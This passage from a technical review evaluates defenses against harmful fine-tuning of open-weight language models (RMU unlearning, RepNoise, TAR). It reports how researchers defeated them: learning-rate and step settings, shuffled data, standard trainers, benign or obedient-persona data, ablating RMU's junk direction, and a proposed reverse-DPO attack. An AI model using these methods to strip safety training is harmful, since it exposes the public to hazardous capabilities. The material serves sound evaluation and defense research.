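Li and colleagues prepared two retain sets to protect the neighboring science, one with general biology papers and one with GitHub passages on subjects such as databases and operating systems. They left out the papers in the biology forget set and used keywords to exclude others on dangerous topics. But unlearning worked better with Wikipedia as the retain set, and they suggest that retain text similar to the forgotten material teaches it to the model again.

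Chen and colleagues later measured the effect for RMU on Zephyr-7B in their work on SRMU. With Wikipedia as the retain set, accuracy fell from 64.7% to 28.8% on biology and from 44.8% to 28.0% on cybersecurity. With retain sets from the same fields, it fell only to 48.5% on biology and 41.1% on cybersecurity, so the model kept about 59% and 81% of its advantage over guessing. The forget and retain sets also overlap more in cybersecurity, where they share 12.3% of their two-word sequences, compared with 5.5% in biology.

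RMU's loss explains why shared text is a problem. Suppose the phrase "we cultured the cells overnight" opens both a dangerous paper and a harmless one. The activation $h$ at its last word is then the same in both papers, because the model has seen the same words up to that point. The forget loss pulls it toward $c\,\mathbf{u}$, while the retain loss pulls it toward its original value $h_0$. If the phrase is equally common in both sets, the activation that minimizes

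$$\|h - c\,\mathbf{u}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h - h_0\|^2$$

is

$$h = h_0 + \frac{c\,\mathbf{u} - h_0}{1 + \alpha}$$

With the usual $\alpha$ of 1,200, the activation moves only 1/1,201 of the way to the target. It can move further later in the papers, where the preceding words differ, but only if the early layers represent that difference. Wikipedia articles on history or sport share far less with the dangerous papers, which makes the task much easier. This lack of similar text probably explains why the model also loses so much introductory virology, since almost nothing in the retain set trains the model to keep it.

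General knowledge, as measured by MMLU in the previous section, also suffered more with the related retain sets than with Wikipedia. One likely reason is that biology papers and programming texts do not protect knowledge of subjects such as law or history. A mixture of Wikipedia and related science might therefore work better than either alone, but these experiments did not test one.

### What a defender has to collect

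A defender using RepNoise needs examples of every kind of harm the defense should cover. The HEx-PHI result suggests that covering every category is not enough. The examples should also come from several sources, with questions in different formats and answers by different writers, because an attacker can easily vary all of these. To test whether the collection is broad enough, the defender should set aside one whole source and use it only for attacks. A random split would give a much more favorable result. The defender should also run each attack on the undefended model, because otherwise a low score might only mean that the attack was weak.

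The data will probably cost far more than the few dollars of computing time needed for training. Li and colleagues spent over 200,000 US dollars on the WMDP questions, or about 48 dollars each for the 4,157 in the larger version. Those questions are a test rather than training data, but the figure gives some idea of what specialists' time costs in these fields. Pairs also take more work than single documents, but Rosati and colleagues found that defenses without paired refusals were much more fragile.

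The pairs are also hazardous to keep. To get unsafe answers, a defender needs a model that will write them, and for HEx-PHI the researchers used one that they had made harmful themselves. The resulting dataset can be used directly to attack a model, as it was in the RepNoise experiments. If it leaked, the defended model would have been trained to resist it, but any other open model would be exposed. The danger is small for advice on picking pockets but much greater for correct, detailed answers about weapons. Whether vague or incorrect answers would work as well for the defense would need to be tested.

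A defender can reduce this risk by collecting material that is only close to the real hazard. Li and colleagues do this by targeting expert-level virology, hoping to also remove the knowledge needed to build a weapon. But a forget set that is safer to keep also resembles ordinary science more closely, so unlearning it may remove more useful knowledge. Li and colleagues think biology allows a reasonable compromise, because a model can forget the history of bioweapons programs without becoming much worse at helping to develop countermeasures. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge, so the researchers propose giving approved users, such as security professionals, access to the original model through a controlled service. A developer who publishes only the unlearned weights can still do this, but must run the service and protect the original weights from theft.

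## Checking what was removed inside the model

Rosati and colleagues believe that RepNoise resists attacks because it removes information about harmful text from every layer. To test this explanation, they compared the defended model's weights and activations with those of undefended models, and retrained the defense with parts of the network frozen. Later researchers ran similar checks on RMU and other unlearning methods, and some tested how reliable these checks are.

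### Which weights changed

The simplest check compares model weights and needs no text. The RepNoise team measured, layer by layer, how far each model's weights were from those of a copy of Llama-2-7B-chat that a strong attack had made harmful. The model defended with the adversarial loss (gradient ascent on the final output only) differed from this copy mainly in its last layers, while the RepNoise model's differences were spread more evenly across the network.

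This fits the idea of a deep defense, but the authors say they can't be certain what the weight changes mean. SpecDef changes some weights enormously without affecting the output, while a small change near the output can alter every answer. Also, even if the weights are far from this harmful copy, another harmful copy may be closer.

### Which layers the defense needs

Freezing layers is more informative because it shows how changing the defense affects the result. Rosati and colleagues froze some layers during RepNoise training and then ran their usual attacks. If the theory is right, freezing the last layers should have little effect and freezing the first layers should have a large one. The table shows harmfulness scores after each attack.

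| Layers frozen during the defense | $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples | $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 examples | $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Output head | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 20 to 31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 10 to 20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

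The defense held with layers 20 to 31 frozen and failed completely with layers 0 to 10 frozen. The two groups are almost the same size, so the number of trainable layers doesn't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the paper that the defense has to change the early layers.

Two of the results are hard to reconcile. Freezing only the last layer let one attack succeed, with a score of 0.67, but freezing layers 20 to 31 did not. If the numbering starts at 0, the larger group includes the last layer, so that layer's importance can't explain the difference. Chance is a more likely explanation, since each score comes from a single run and the method is sensitive to its random seed.

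The model with frozen early layers was also easier to attack than the undefended one. After the mildest attack, it scored 0.73, while the undefended model scored 0.47. A lack of protection alone would not explain this gap. Perhaps the settings that suit the whole network do damage when only the later layers can change.

Even without these irregularities, freezing shows only where the defense acts. The table would look much the same whether early changes remove harmful information, rearrange it so that later layers can't use it, or make training harder in some other way.

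### Reading the next token at every layer

The RepNoise team measured how much probability each layer gives to harmful text. They applied the output head to each layer's activations on 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, then averaged the log probability of the actual tokens. The adversarial loss lowered the probability of harmful text mostly toward the last layer, while RepNoise lowered it fairly evenly throughout the network, as the theory predicts.

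However, RepNoise's layer-by-layer ascent trains the model on this measurement. The plots therefore show that training achieved its objective, but they are not independent evidence that the information is gone.

A low probability can also mean that the output head no longer fits the activations. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) tested for this in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*. They ran the original model on a question and its answer, and replaced the activations at one layer with those of the unlearned model. If the original model's remaining layers still predicted the answer, the unlearned model's activations must have contained it in a form those layers could use.

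For comparison, the researchers repeated the procedure with a model that had never trained on the forgotten facts. Let $\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}$ be the drop in the answer's log probability when the activations at layer $l$ come from the unlearned model, and $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ the drop when they come from the model that never saw the facts. The share erased at that layer is

$$\text{LER}_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\Delta_l^{\text{unl}}}{\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

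where clipping keeps the result between 0 and 1. The overall score averages this share over the layers where $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds 0.05, and gives more weight to layers with a larger $\Delta_l^{\text{ret}}$.

In one example, the forgotten answer was "historical fiction", and the unlearning method had trained the model to say that it didn't know. At layer 13, the two drops were 0.299 and 1.299, so only 23% of the knowledge was missing. The same calculation with the output head gave 100%. Over all layers, patching gave a score of 0.21, while the output head gave 0.80, which looks like nearly complete erasure.

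Such a large disagreement seems to be unusual. Lee and colleagues also tested whether each measure could distinguish 30 models that had trained on the facts from 30 that had not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the output head scored 0.927 and patching 0.971. The models had a billion parameters and the facts were about invented people and books, so the figures may not apply to hazardous knowledge.

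A developer who wants to test RepNoise this way has the original model, but usually lacks a comparison model that never saw harmful text. The calculation still works without one, but the result no longer has a fixed scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out the comparison model hardly changed the ranking of 150 unlearned models (rank correlation 0.994).

### Principal components before and after an attack

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. Plotting the activations along the first two directions gives a two-dimensional picture of a 4,096-dimensional space. Rosati and colleagues made such plots from the last layer's activations for 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts.

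In the original model and after training with the adversarial loss, the harmful texts were spread out and had a visible structure. After RepNoise they clustered much more tightly, although one of the two components still separated them from the harmless texts. The authors take the tighter grouping as a sign that the representations of harmful text have become less useful.

But a smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean less information, since a later layer with larger weights could undo a uniform shrinking. The plot also leaves out 4,094 dimensions and covers only the last layer, so it can't show how far the change extends into earlier layers.

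The plots made after successful attacks are harder to reconcile with the theory. When an attack defeated the adversarial loss, the activations largely returned to their original arrangement. The authors defeated RepNoise with 10,000 examples at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-4}$, which raised the harmfulness score to 0.74. The activations for both harmful and harmless texts then collapsed onto what the authors call "some kind of manifold", meaning a curve or surface, instead of returning to their original arrangement.

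The layer-by-layer token probabilities, by contrast, looked much like those of an undefended model after an attack. The attacker had restored the harmful behavior without restoring the original geometry, as one would expect if a network can produce the same behavior in many ways. A defender who checked only the principal components might wrongly conclude that the model was still safe.

### What a linear probe can detect

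Linear probes are the most direct test of the information claim. The RepNoise team ran 15,000 question-answer pairs from BeaverTails, half of them unsafe, through each model and averaged each pair's activations at every layer. They trained a linear classifier on 80% of the pairs to predict whether a pair was harmful, tested it on the other 3,000, and repeated this with ten random seeds.

The probes worked best in the middle layers and poorly in the early ones. Attacking the undefended model did not make the probes more accurate. The authors conclude that harmful fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to use information it already has.

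The researchers first probed an early version of RepNoise with $\beta = 4$. Accuracy was clearly lower than for the original model or the adversarial loss ($p < 5\times10^{-12}$), which they present as evidence that RepNoise removes information about harmfulness. When they repeated the test with $\beta = 0.001$, the setting behind the main results, accuracy fell by an average of only 0.003 compared with the original model ($p = 0.065$), or about nine more mistakes on a test set of 3,000 pairs.

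If missing information caused the resistance, the model that had lost more of it should have been harder to attack, but the hyperparameter tests described earlier showed the opposite. The model with $\beta = 4$, which had clearly lost information, scored 0.65 after a strong attack, close to the undefended model's 0.73. The model with $\beta = 0.001$, which had lost almost none, scored only 0.12.

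Two settings are too few to establish a general relationship, especially for such an unstable method. The model with $\beta = 4$ that the team attacked also may not be the one they probed. The ten repetitions seem to vary only the training of the probe, so the small $p$-value applies only to these models, not to RepNoise in general. Still, the paper's strongest evidence of removal comes from a setting that hardly works as a defense.

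Rosati and colleagues suggest that the ascent term may cause the larger drop in accuracy. If $\beta$ is instead the weight of the noise term, as in their algorithm, the comparison suggests that strong noise lowers probe accuracy without providing much resistance.

A defender of the theory could reply that these probes test only whether the activations reveal that a text is harmful, while an attacker needs the content of the harmful answer. Suppose two texts about picking pockets and two about forgery all produce the same activations, while four harmless texts each produce distinct ones. A probe can then identify the harmful texts perfectly, but the shared activations don't indicate whether "wallet" or "signature" comes next.

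This reply is convincing. If RepNoise worked perfectly, harmful answers would look like noise and harmless ones would not, so even a simple classifier could probably tell them apart. And if the probes' averages include the question's activations, as the description suggests, they contain information that the mask was designed to keep.

But the reply also undermines the result for $\beta = 4$. If a probe for harmfulness doesn't measure harmful content, a drop in its accuracy isn't evidence that the content is gone. In that case, the probes neither support nor refute the claim that RepNoise works by removing information.

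A better probe would use only harmful answers and leave out the question's tokens. It could predict which of the 14 BeaverTails categories an answer belongs to or, better, which word comes next. This would still measure only the information a linear classifier can use, and a fine-tuned network can use more. Rosati and colleagues also warn that probes can rely on accidental correlations in the data.

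### How much of RMU's effect is junk

RMU should be easier to analyze because its target is a single vector. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai tested whether that vector merely hides knowledge the model still has. They compared the activations of Zephyr-7B and its RMU version on a few hazardous prompts to estimate the direction of the added "junk". They then prevented the RMU model from writing along this direction, without further training.

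The model's answers became mostly coherent again, and the intervention recovered about 71% of the accuracy RMU had removed on WMDP biology and 45% on cybersecurity. Applied to the scores Li and colleagues reported, this recovery would raise biology from 31% to about 54% and cybersecurity from 28% to about 35%. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore came from interference with knowledge that was still in the network.

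The rest of the lost accuracy did not return. On a question about drug resistance in influenza, for instance, the repaired model wrote a fluent sentence but denied a fact that the original model had stated correctly. Arditi and Chughtai call this part of the effect deep. They suspect that RMU redirects neurons that used to help with hazardous subjects so that they produce junk instead, but their experiments on this were inconclusive. A poor estimate of the direction could also explain part of the remaining gap, so the gap does not prove that 29% of the biology knowledge is permanently gone.

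Feng, Xu and colleagues warn in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that some tests for hidden knowledge put substantial new information into the model, so a model might appear to remember something it had just learned from the test. This is a serious concern for tests that involve training, but much less so here, because blocking one direction per subject could hardly supply the answers to hundreds of different questions.

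The patching method gives a similar result on its own dataset of invented facts. The RMU model that Lee and colleagues selected had an erasure score of 0.667, below the 0.77 threshold that best separated models with the knowledge from models without it. This score may overstate how much RMU erased. Patching junk activations into the original model would disrupt its later layers even if the knowledge were still there, and the score would count that disruption as erasure.

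RMU does better when the tester can't change the model. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* compared eight methods using the models' answers, their token scores and probes, and found RMU among the robust ones. With ELM, one of the less robust methods, accuracy recovered to 57.3% when the researchers added Hindi filler text to the prompt. These results are consistent with Arditi and Chughtai's, because someone with the weights can switch off the junk, which is hard to do with a prompt.

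RMU's low scores also don't seem to be a hidden form of refusal. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* searched models from six unlearning methods for a direction that controls refusals, and found a clean one only in an RMU variant called ILU-RMU.

In a comment on Arditi and Chughtai's note, one of RMU's developers said the RMU paper had mainly considered a company that fine-tunes models for customers and can apply unlearning afterwards. In that setting, customers can't edit the activations. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have this protection. Keeping the original weights private would help a little, since Arditi and Chughtai needed both the original and the unlearned model to estimate the direction.

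### Comparing models before and after relearning

A further check adds a third model that has relearned the forgotten material. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) asked whether an unlearned model's activations could be used to predict how easily its knowledge will return. Their main experiments used gradient ascent and other methods that train on the model's outputs, so they provide only indirect evidence about RMU and RepNoise.

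After a single request to forget some text, the activations of the 6-billion-parameter model Yi-6B had barely changed, and one pass over the forgotten text restored most of the lost accuracy. The researchers then made 100 successive requests, using gradient ascent at three learning rates. They measured the change in activations by the mean PCA distance, which is how far the average activation moved within the plane of the original model's first two principal components, averaged over the layers. The original model's accuracy on the forgotten text was 78.9%.

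| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$ | about 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% | 104.6 |

The accuracies after unlearning are low for all three models, but the distances distinguish the two that recovered from the one that did not. However, that third model was ruined. Its accuracy on the text it was supposed to remember had fallen from 65.5% to zero, and relearning raised it only to 1.8%. A large distance can therefore indicate general damage rather than successful forgetting.

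Xu and colleagues also use centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether texts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in another. CKA subtracts the average activation first, so adding the same junk vector to the activations of every dangerous text would not change it. Rotating all activations together does not change it either. In Lee and colleagues' test with 60 models, CKA scored 0.648, which is not far above chance. The mean PCA distance could also miss RMU's change, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions lies almost entirely outside any given plane.

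Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting, selective forgetting with a method that updates only the most influential weights. It lowered accuracy to 37.8% on the forgotten text and 55.9% on the retained text, with a distance of 11.8. Relearning raised accuracy on the forgotten text to only 46.9%. Yet another model in the table recovered completely from almost the same distance, 11.5.

The two models differed in their relearning data as well as their methods. The model in the table relearned from the forgotten text itself, while the other relearned only from retained text. In the main experiments, as little as 10% of the forgotten text restored performance. Xu and colleagues therefore claim that their measures predict recovery only for a fixed amount and source of relearning data, and they recommend using them alongside relearning tests.

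## How long RepNoise holds under further training

RepNoise withstood every attack in the main tests by Rosati and colleagues. Other researchers later repeated the attacks with the training examples in a different order, and some of their runs left the defended model about as harmful as the undefended one.

### The original attacks

Each main attack trained Llama-2-7B-chat for one epoch on 1,000 or 10,000 BeaverTails examples, which is 250 or 2,500 steps at batch size 4. Rosati and colleagues picked three learning rates from a fairly narrow usable range. Below $3\times10^{-5}$ the undefended model did not become very harmful, and at $5\times10^{-4}$ it often stopped writing fluent text. The table shows harmfulness scores, with the attacker's learning rate and number of examples at the start of each row.

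| Attack | No defense | Additional safety training | Vaccine ($\rho = 1$) | Gradient ascent | Adversarial loss | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| $3\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
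| $6\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| $6\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| $8\times10^{-5}$, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Only RepNoise kept the score low throughout. Security Vectors came closest, but it relies on the defender controlling the fine-tuning. The defender trains a small adapter to give harmful answers and keeps it switched on while the customer fine-tunes the model. The combined model already produces the harmful answers, so the loss is small and the other weights barely change. The developer of an open-weight model can't enforce this, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the adapter out.

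Additional safety training, which taught the model to refuse 10,000 more harmful questions, gave no protection. After the mildest attack, this model scored 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the model without the extra training.

On toxic text, the adversarial loss defense failed abruptly when the learning rate doubled, scoring 0.00 at $3\times10^{-5}$ and 0.77 at $6\times10^{-5}$. Testing only the lower rate would have made it look perfect. RepNoise stayed at or below 0.07.

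RepNoise fails all six BeaverTails attacks by the standard the group recommended in its earlier paper, which sets the limit at the original model's score of 0.05. The attacked RepNoise models scored between 0.08 and 0.13. A GPT-4-class judge rated the original model 1.23 on a five-point scale of harmfulness. After the strongest attack, it rated the undefended model 4.27 and the RepNoise model 1.81, so the defended model had become somewhat more harmful but was still much closer to the original than to the undefended model.

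### When the attacked model breaks down

Rosati and colleagues repeated the six attacks on a larger Llama model and four Qwen 1.5 chat models. The table gives the lowest and highest scores across the attacks.

| Model | No defense | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.47–0.74 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.73–0.79 | 0.00–0.05 |
| Qwen-0.5B-chat | 0.50–0.73 | 0.00–0.12 |
| Qwen-1.8B-chat | 0.72–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 |
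| Qwen-4B-chat | 0.72–0.77 | 0.00–0.10 |
| Qwen-7B-chat | 0.70–0.76 | 0.00–0.01 |

These scores look better than the main model's, but according to the paper, a very low score often means that the model's output has "completely" degraded. Before the attack, the defended Qwen-4B model refused a question about whether one can steal corn from the roadside. Partway through the mildest attack, it answered that corn "is considered stolen by people who are eating corn". The 13-billion-parameter Llama still gave a fluent refusal at the end of the same attack. The results table doesn't mark which scores come from broken models, so a reader can't tell how many of the zeros are refusals.

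Whether a collapse counts as a successful defense depends on what the attacker loses. Some researchers have deliberately tried to build models that collapse this way, and the RepNoise paper borrows their term for them, "self-destructing" models. If every attempt to make a model harmful ruined it, the attacker would end up with nothing useful. The model would also meet the formal resistance condition, which only requires the harmfulness score to stay below a threshold.

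But an attacker who ruins a copy of the model loses only that training run. They still have the original download and can try again with a lower learning rate, fewer steps or a different optimizer. The undefended Llama model also scores 0.00 when trained at $5\times10^{-4}$, so a collapse shows that one particular attack failed. It counts as resistance only if the attacker can't easily find settings that avoid it.

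Collapse could also harm legitimate users. The 7-billion-parameter Llama learned the harmless structured-data tasks well after RepNoise, but the paper reports no such test for the Qwen models or the larger Llama. A defended model that collapses when trained on 1,000 harmful examples at a low learning rate might also collapse when someone trains it on medical notes. Without that test, a score of 0.00 could mean that the model collapses under fine-tuning in general.

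Testers can detect the problem by measuring perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on ordinary text. Rosati and colleagues' 2026 paper on convergence rates flags attacked models whose perplexity has more than doubled. This is a clear improvement over the RepNoise tables, where most scores have no such flag.

### Higher learning rates and longer training

A separate sweep of the learning rate does mark the broken models, with an asterisk:

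| Attacker's learning rate | No defense | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| $2\times10^{-5}$ | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| $4\times10^{-5}$ | 0.72 | 0.00* |
| $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| $7\times10^{-5}$ | 0.77 | 0.00* |
| $9\times10^{-5}$ | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| $1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.74 | 0.08 |
| $5\times10^{-4}$ | 0.00* | 0.00* |

At learning rates of $4\times10^{-5}$ and $7\times10^{-5}$, the attack ruined the defended model but left the undefended one fluent. The defended model survived rates just above each of these, so its collapse doesn't depend on the learning rate in any simple way. This irregularity is another sign that single runs are unreliable.

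No attack in the sweep succeeds against RepNoise, but the sweep skips from $1\times10^{-4}$ to $5\times10^{-4}$, and the defense fails at a learning rate in between. In the successful attack mentioned earlier, Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 examples at $3\times10^{-4}$ and raised the defended model's score to 0.74, as high as any attack in the main table raised the undefended model's. They say that RepNoise withstood every lower rate. They left this attack out of the main comparison because they wanted to show settings at which other methods had some success.

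Training for two passes over the 10,000 examples also defeated RepNoise at learning rates of $8\times10^{-5}$ and above, although one pass at $8\times10^{-5}$ had not.

At a learning rate of $8\times10^{-5}$, the undefended model became harmful within 250 steps, while the defended one withstood 2,500 and failed by 5,000. This suggests that with RepNoise, an attacker needs at least ten times as many steps at that rate. At $3\times10^{-4}$, the attacker would need no more than 2,500 steps, which took Rosati and colleagues about 26 minutes on four A40 GPUs and would cost roughly 60 Canadian cents at the rental price they quote.

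A tenfold increase in the very small effort an attack requires could still stop someone who downloads a model, runs a tutorial script once and gives up, but it would not stop anyone willing to search for a better learning rate. A footnote in the paper acknowledges that RepNoise "should not yet be considered as a comprehensive defence".

### The same attack with shuffled data

The most important independent test changed only the order of the training examples in the original attack. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, used the official RepNoise model, the original code, data and settings, and the same harmfulness classifier. The original code presented the examples in a fixed order, so repeating an attack always gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times.

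At learning rates of $6\times10^{-5}$ and $8\times10^{-5}$, the most harmful of the five defended models scored almost the same as an attacked model with no defense. When the researchers turned shuffling off again, they reproduced the published scores, which also lay within the range of the shuffled runs. The published scores were therefore correct, but each came from a single ordering of the data.

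The randomness in this test comes from the attack, while the defended model stays the same. In the seed problem described earlier, a different seed for the defense produced a weaker model. A developer can choose the best of several defended models before release, but cannot control how the attacker shuffles the data.

An attacker needs only one success and can keep the best result. If a single run succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ runs is

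$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, the chance that at least one run succeeds is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. Five attacks with 10,000 examples would take a little over two hours on the hardware above and cost about three Canadian dollars. Qi and colleagues plot the average and range of their five runs rather than the individual scores, so the value of $p$ is uncertain. But even a small value would give good odds to an attacker willing to repeat the attack many times.

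The researchers then replaced the original training program with Hugging Face's standard trainer, keeping the model, data and hyperparameters the same. The two programs differ slightly in their optimizers and in which tokens count toward the loss. The standard trainer broke the defense more consistently and left the defended model as vulnerable as the undefended one. Most people who fine-tune models use a ready-made trainer like this, so this result is probably a better guide than the original table to what would happen after release.

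Random sampling is unlikely to explain the difference. Qi and colleagues mention sampled answers in their appendix, whereas the original tests always used the most likely next token. But when Rosati and colleagues compared the two methods on three attacked RepNoise models, the scores differed by at most 0.02.

### A second defense with the same problem

Other defenses resemble RepNoise in this respect. Qi and colleagues also examined TAR, which first pushes activations on dangerous text toward random vectors and then trains the model against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) and call it the first method to be robust in their tests, which implies that the earlier methods they compared it with were not.

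TAR's developers reported that a defended Llama-3-8B model scored near chance on WMDP biology after two attacks and about 45% after a third. Qi and colleagues repeated each attack five times with different seeds. The best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's accuracy. The developers had meant to shuffle the data, but Qi and colleagues found that a later step in the code could restore a fixed order or override the chosen seed.

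Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. In those runs, the gradients were very large during the first few steps, and the loss spiked before the model had learned anything. Increasing the learning rate more gradually removed the spike, and the attack then restored most of the lost accuracy in every run. The defense had apparently depended on an unstable start to training. They do not report the same analysis for RepNoise, but the collapsed Qwen models are a good reason to do it.

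### Harmless data as an attack

An attacker may not need harmful examples. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the official RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples and found that it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. In one of the two sets of examples they used, the answers come from a persona that describes itself as absolutely obedient. The other set contains ordinary instructions and answers, which earlier researchers had selected because the model represents them similarly to harmful ones.

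Each attack made 25 passes over the data. The researchers estimate that this took between a third and a half of the computation of an attack with 10,000 BeaverTails examples. They tested the results on three sets of harmful questions, with five runs for each. The persona test somewhat overstates the effect of training because the test questions also came with instructions to be obedient. The results for ordinary instructions don't have this problem.

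Qi and colleagues argue that a model cannot recover information from data that doesn't contain it, so RepNoise must have left the harmful information in place. The argument is strong for specialized facts, such as the details of a pathogen, but weaker for the pickpocketing question, because a model could put together an answer from ordinary knowledge of pockets, crowds and distraction once it attempted one. Either way, the attacker gets the answer with little effort.

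There were earlier signs of this weakness in the RepNoise paper. When Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a defended model on ten examples of an obedient persona, its harmfulness rose from 1.03 to 3.4 on the five-point scale, versus 1.02 to 4.2 without the defense. After training on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, the defended model scored 2.13 and the undefended one 1.68. The first result is a partial defense at best, and in the second the defended model did worse, although the paper states that RepNoise defends against both attacks. This version of RepNoise used a much larger $\beta$ than the main one, which limits the comparison.

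They also trained the models on one of the five structured-data tasks before running the mildest BeaverTails attack. The harmless training alone did not make the undefended model harmful, but it made the later attack more effective. The undefended model ended between 0.55 and 0.75, compared with 0.47 when the attack came first. The defended model stayed at 0.08 or below with four of the tasks but reached 0.27 with the fifth, which used news articles in Dutch and English. They conclude that further harmless training might undo the defense. If so, an ordinary user could weaken it by accident.

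### Training on preferences

All of these attacks use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce a given answer. Developers also train models on preferences, and an attacker can do the same with the preferences reversed. Rosati and colleagues did not test one such attack, reverse DPO, but they call it a critical topic for future research.

DPO, or direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers to the same question. In the reversed version, the harmful answer $h$ is the preferred one and the refusal $r$ the rejected one. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the released model gives an answer and $p_\theta$ the probability after some training. The loss for one pair is

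$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(h)}{p_0(h)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(r)}{p_0(r)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\lambda$ controls how far the model may move from its starting point. RepNoise makes harmful answers very improbable, which raises the ordinary loss on them. The DPO loss compares each answer only with the released model's own probability for it, so it starts at $\log 2$, or 0.69, with or without the defense.

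The loss can also fall without the harmful answer becoming more likely. With $\lambda = 0.1$, lowering only the log probability of the refusal by 10 reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.31. Reverse DPO might therefore remove the refusals without rebuilding the damaged answers, and the model might then produce nonsense. Removing the refusals might instead make the harmful answers easier to restore. The formula does not show which would happen, so this experiment is needed to support a claim that RepNoise resists harmful training in general.

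### What a durability test should vary

Rosati has accepted the main criticism, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about how to test defenses like RepNoise. In the 2026 paper on convergence rates, he and his colleagues write that existing methods of training resistance "fail under systematic evaluation", citing both Qi and colleagues and their own relearning tests on biology questions. Qi and colleagues credit RepNoise and TAR as early progress and think that such defenses may still make attacks harder in some cases.

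A test of RepNoise should cover learning rates from those too low to make the undefended model harmful to those high enough to ruin it, spaced closely enough to catch a failure like the one at $3\times10^{-4}$. It should also run every attack on the undefended model, to rule out weak attacks, and measure fluency, to rule out broken models.

Five shuffled runs are enough to expose a defense that fails often, but they can't show that failures are rare. If all five attacks fail, the success rate per attempt could still be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 failed attacks in a row. The tester should also confirm that changing the seed changes the order of the data, given what happened with TAR.

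The worst result matters more than the average, because an attacker will use whatever works. The TAR paper reports the mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of the same fine-tuning method on the same biology dataset. Suppose 27 attacks leave a model's WMDP accuracy at 25% and one raises it to 65%. The average is 26.4%, close to random guessing, even though one attack defeated the defense.

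The attacks should use at least two training programs, including a common ready-made trainer, and should cover both full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters. TAR's developers found that a LoRA attack largely broke their defense, even though full fine-tuning with the same hyperparameters had been much less successful in their tests. Some attacks should train on harmful examples from sources the defender did not use, some on harmless examples, and some on harmless examples followed by harmful ones.

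A result for one model may not carry over to another. In their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, Li and colleagues tested attacks and defenses under uniform conditions and found that a defense's effectiveness depended on the model's architecture and on whether the model had already been through safety training. Developers using RepNoise would therefore need to repeat the tests on each model they intend to release, and on more than one run of the defense.

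Such a testing program is affordable for a model of this size. Combining six learning rates, five seeds, two trainers and four datasets gives 240 attacks. If each took as long as the original attack with 10,000 examples, all 240 would take 104 hours on four A40 GPUs and cost about 146 Canadian dollars.

No test can cover every change to the weights, and RepNoise was not designed to withstand some of them, such as pruning. Qi and colleagues suggest following the example of safe makers, who certify a product against a stated threat. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for a language model would list the training methods, data, range of learning rates, number of attempts and amount of compute that the defense withstood.

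## How long random-vector unlearning holds, and all methods on one test

A few dozen steps of further training undo RMU, even when the training text doesn't contain the hazardous knowledge. Li and colleagues had already found that fine-tuning an RMU model on the whole forget set restores the knowledge, but the model could have relearned it from that set. To test whether the knowledge was still in the weights, later researchers needed training data that could not supply the answers.

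### Ten passages of ordinary biology

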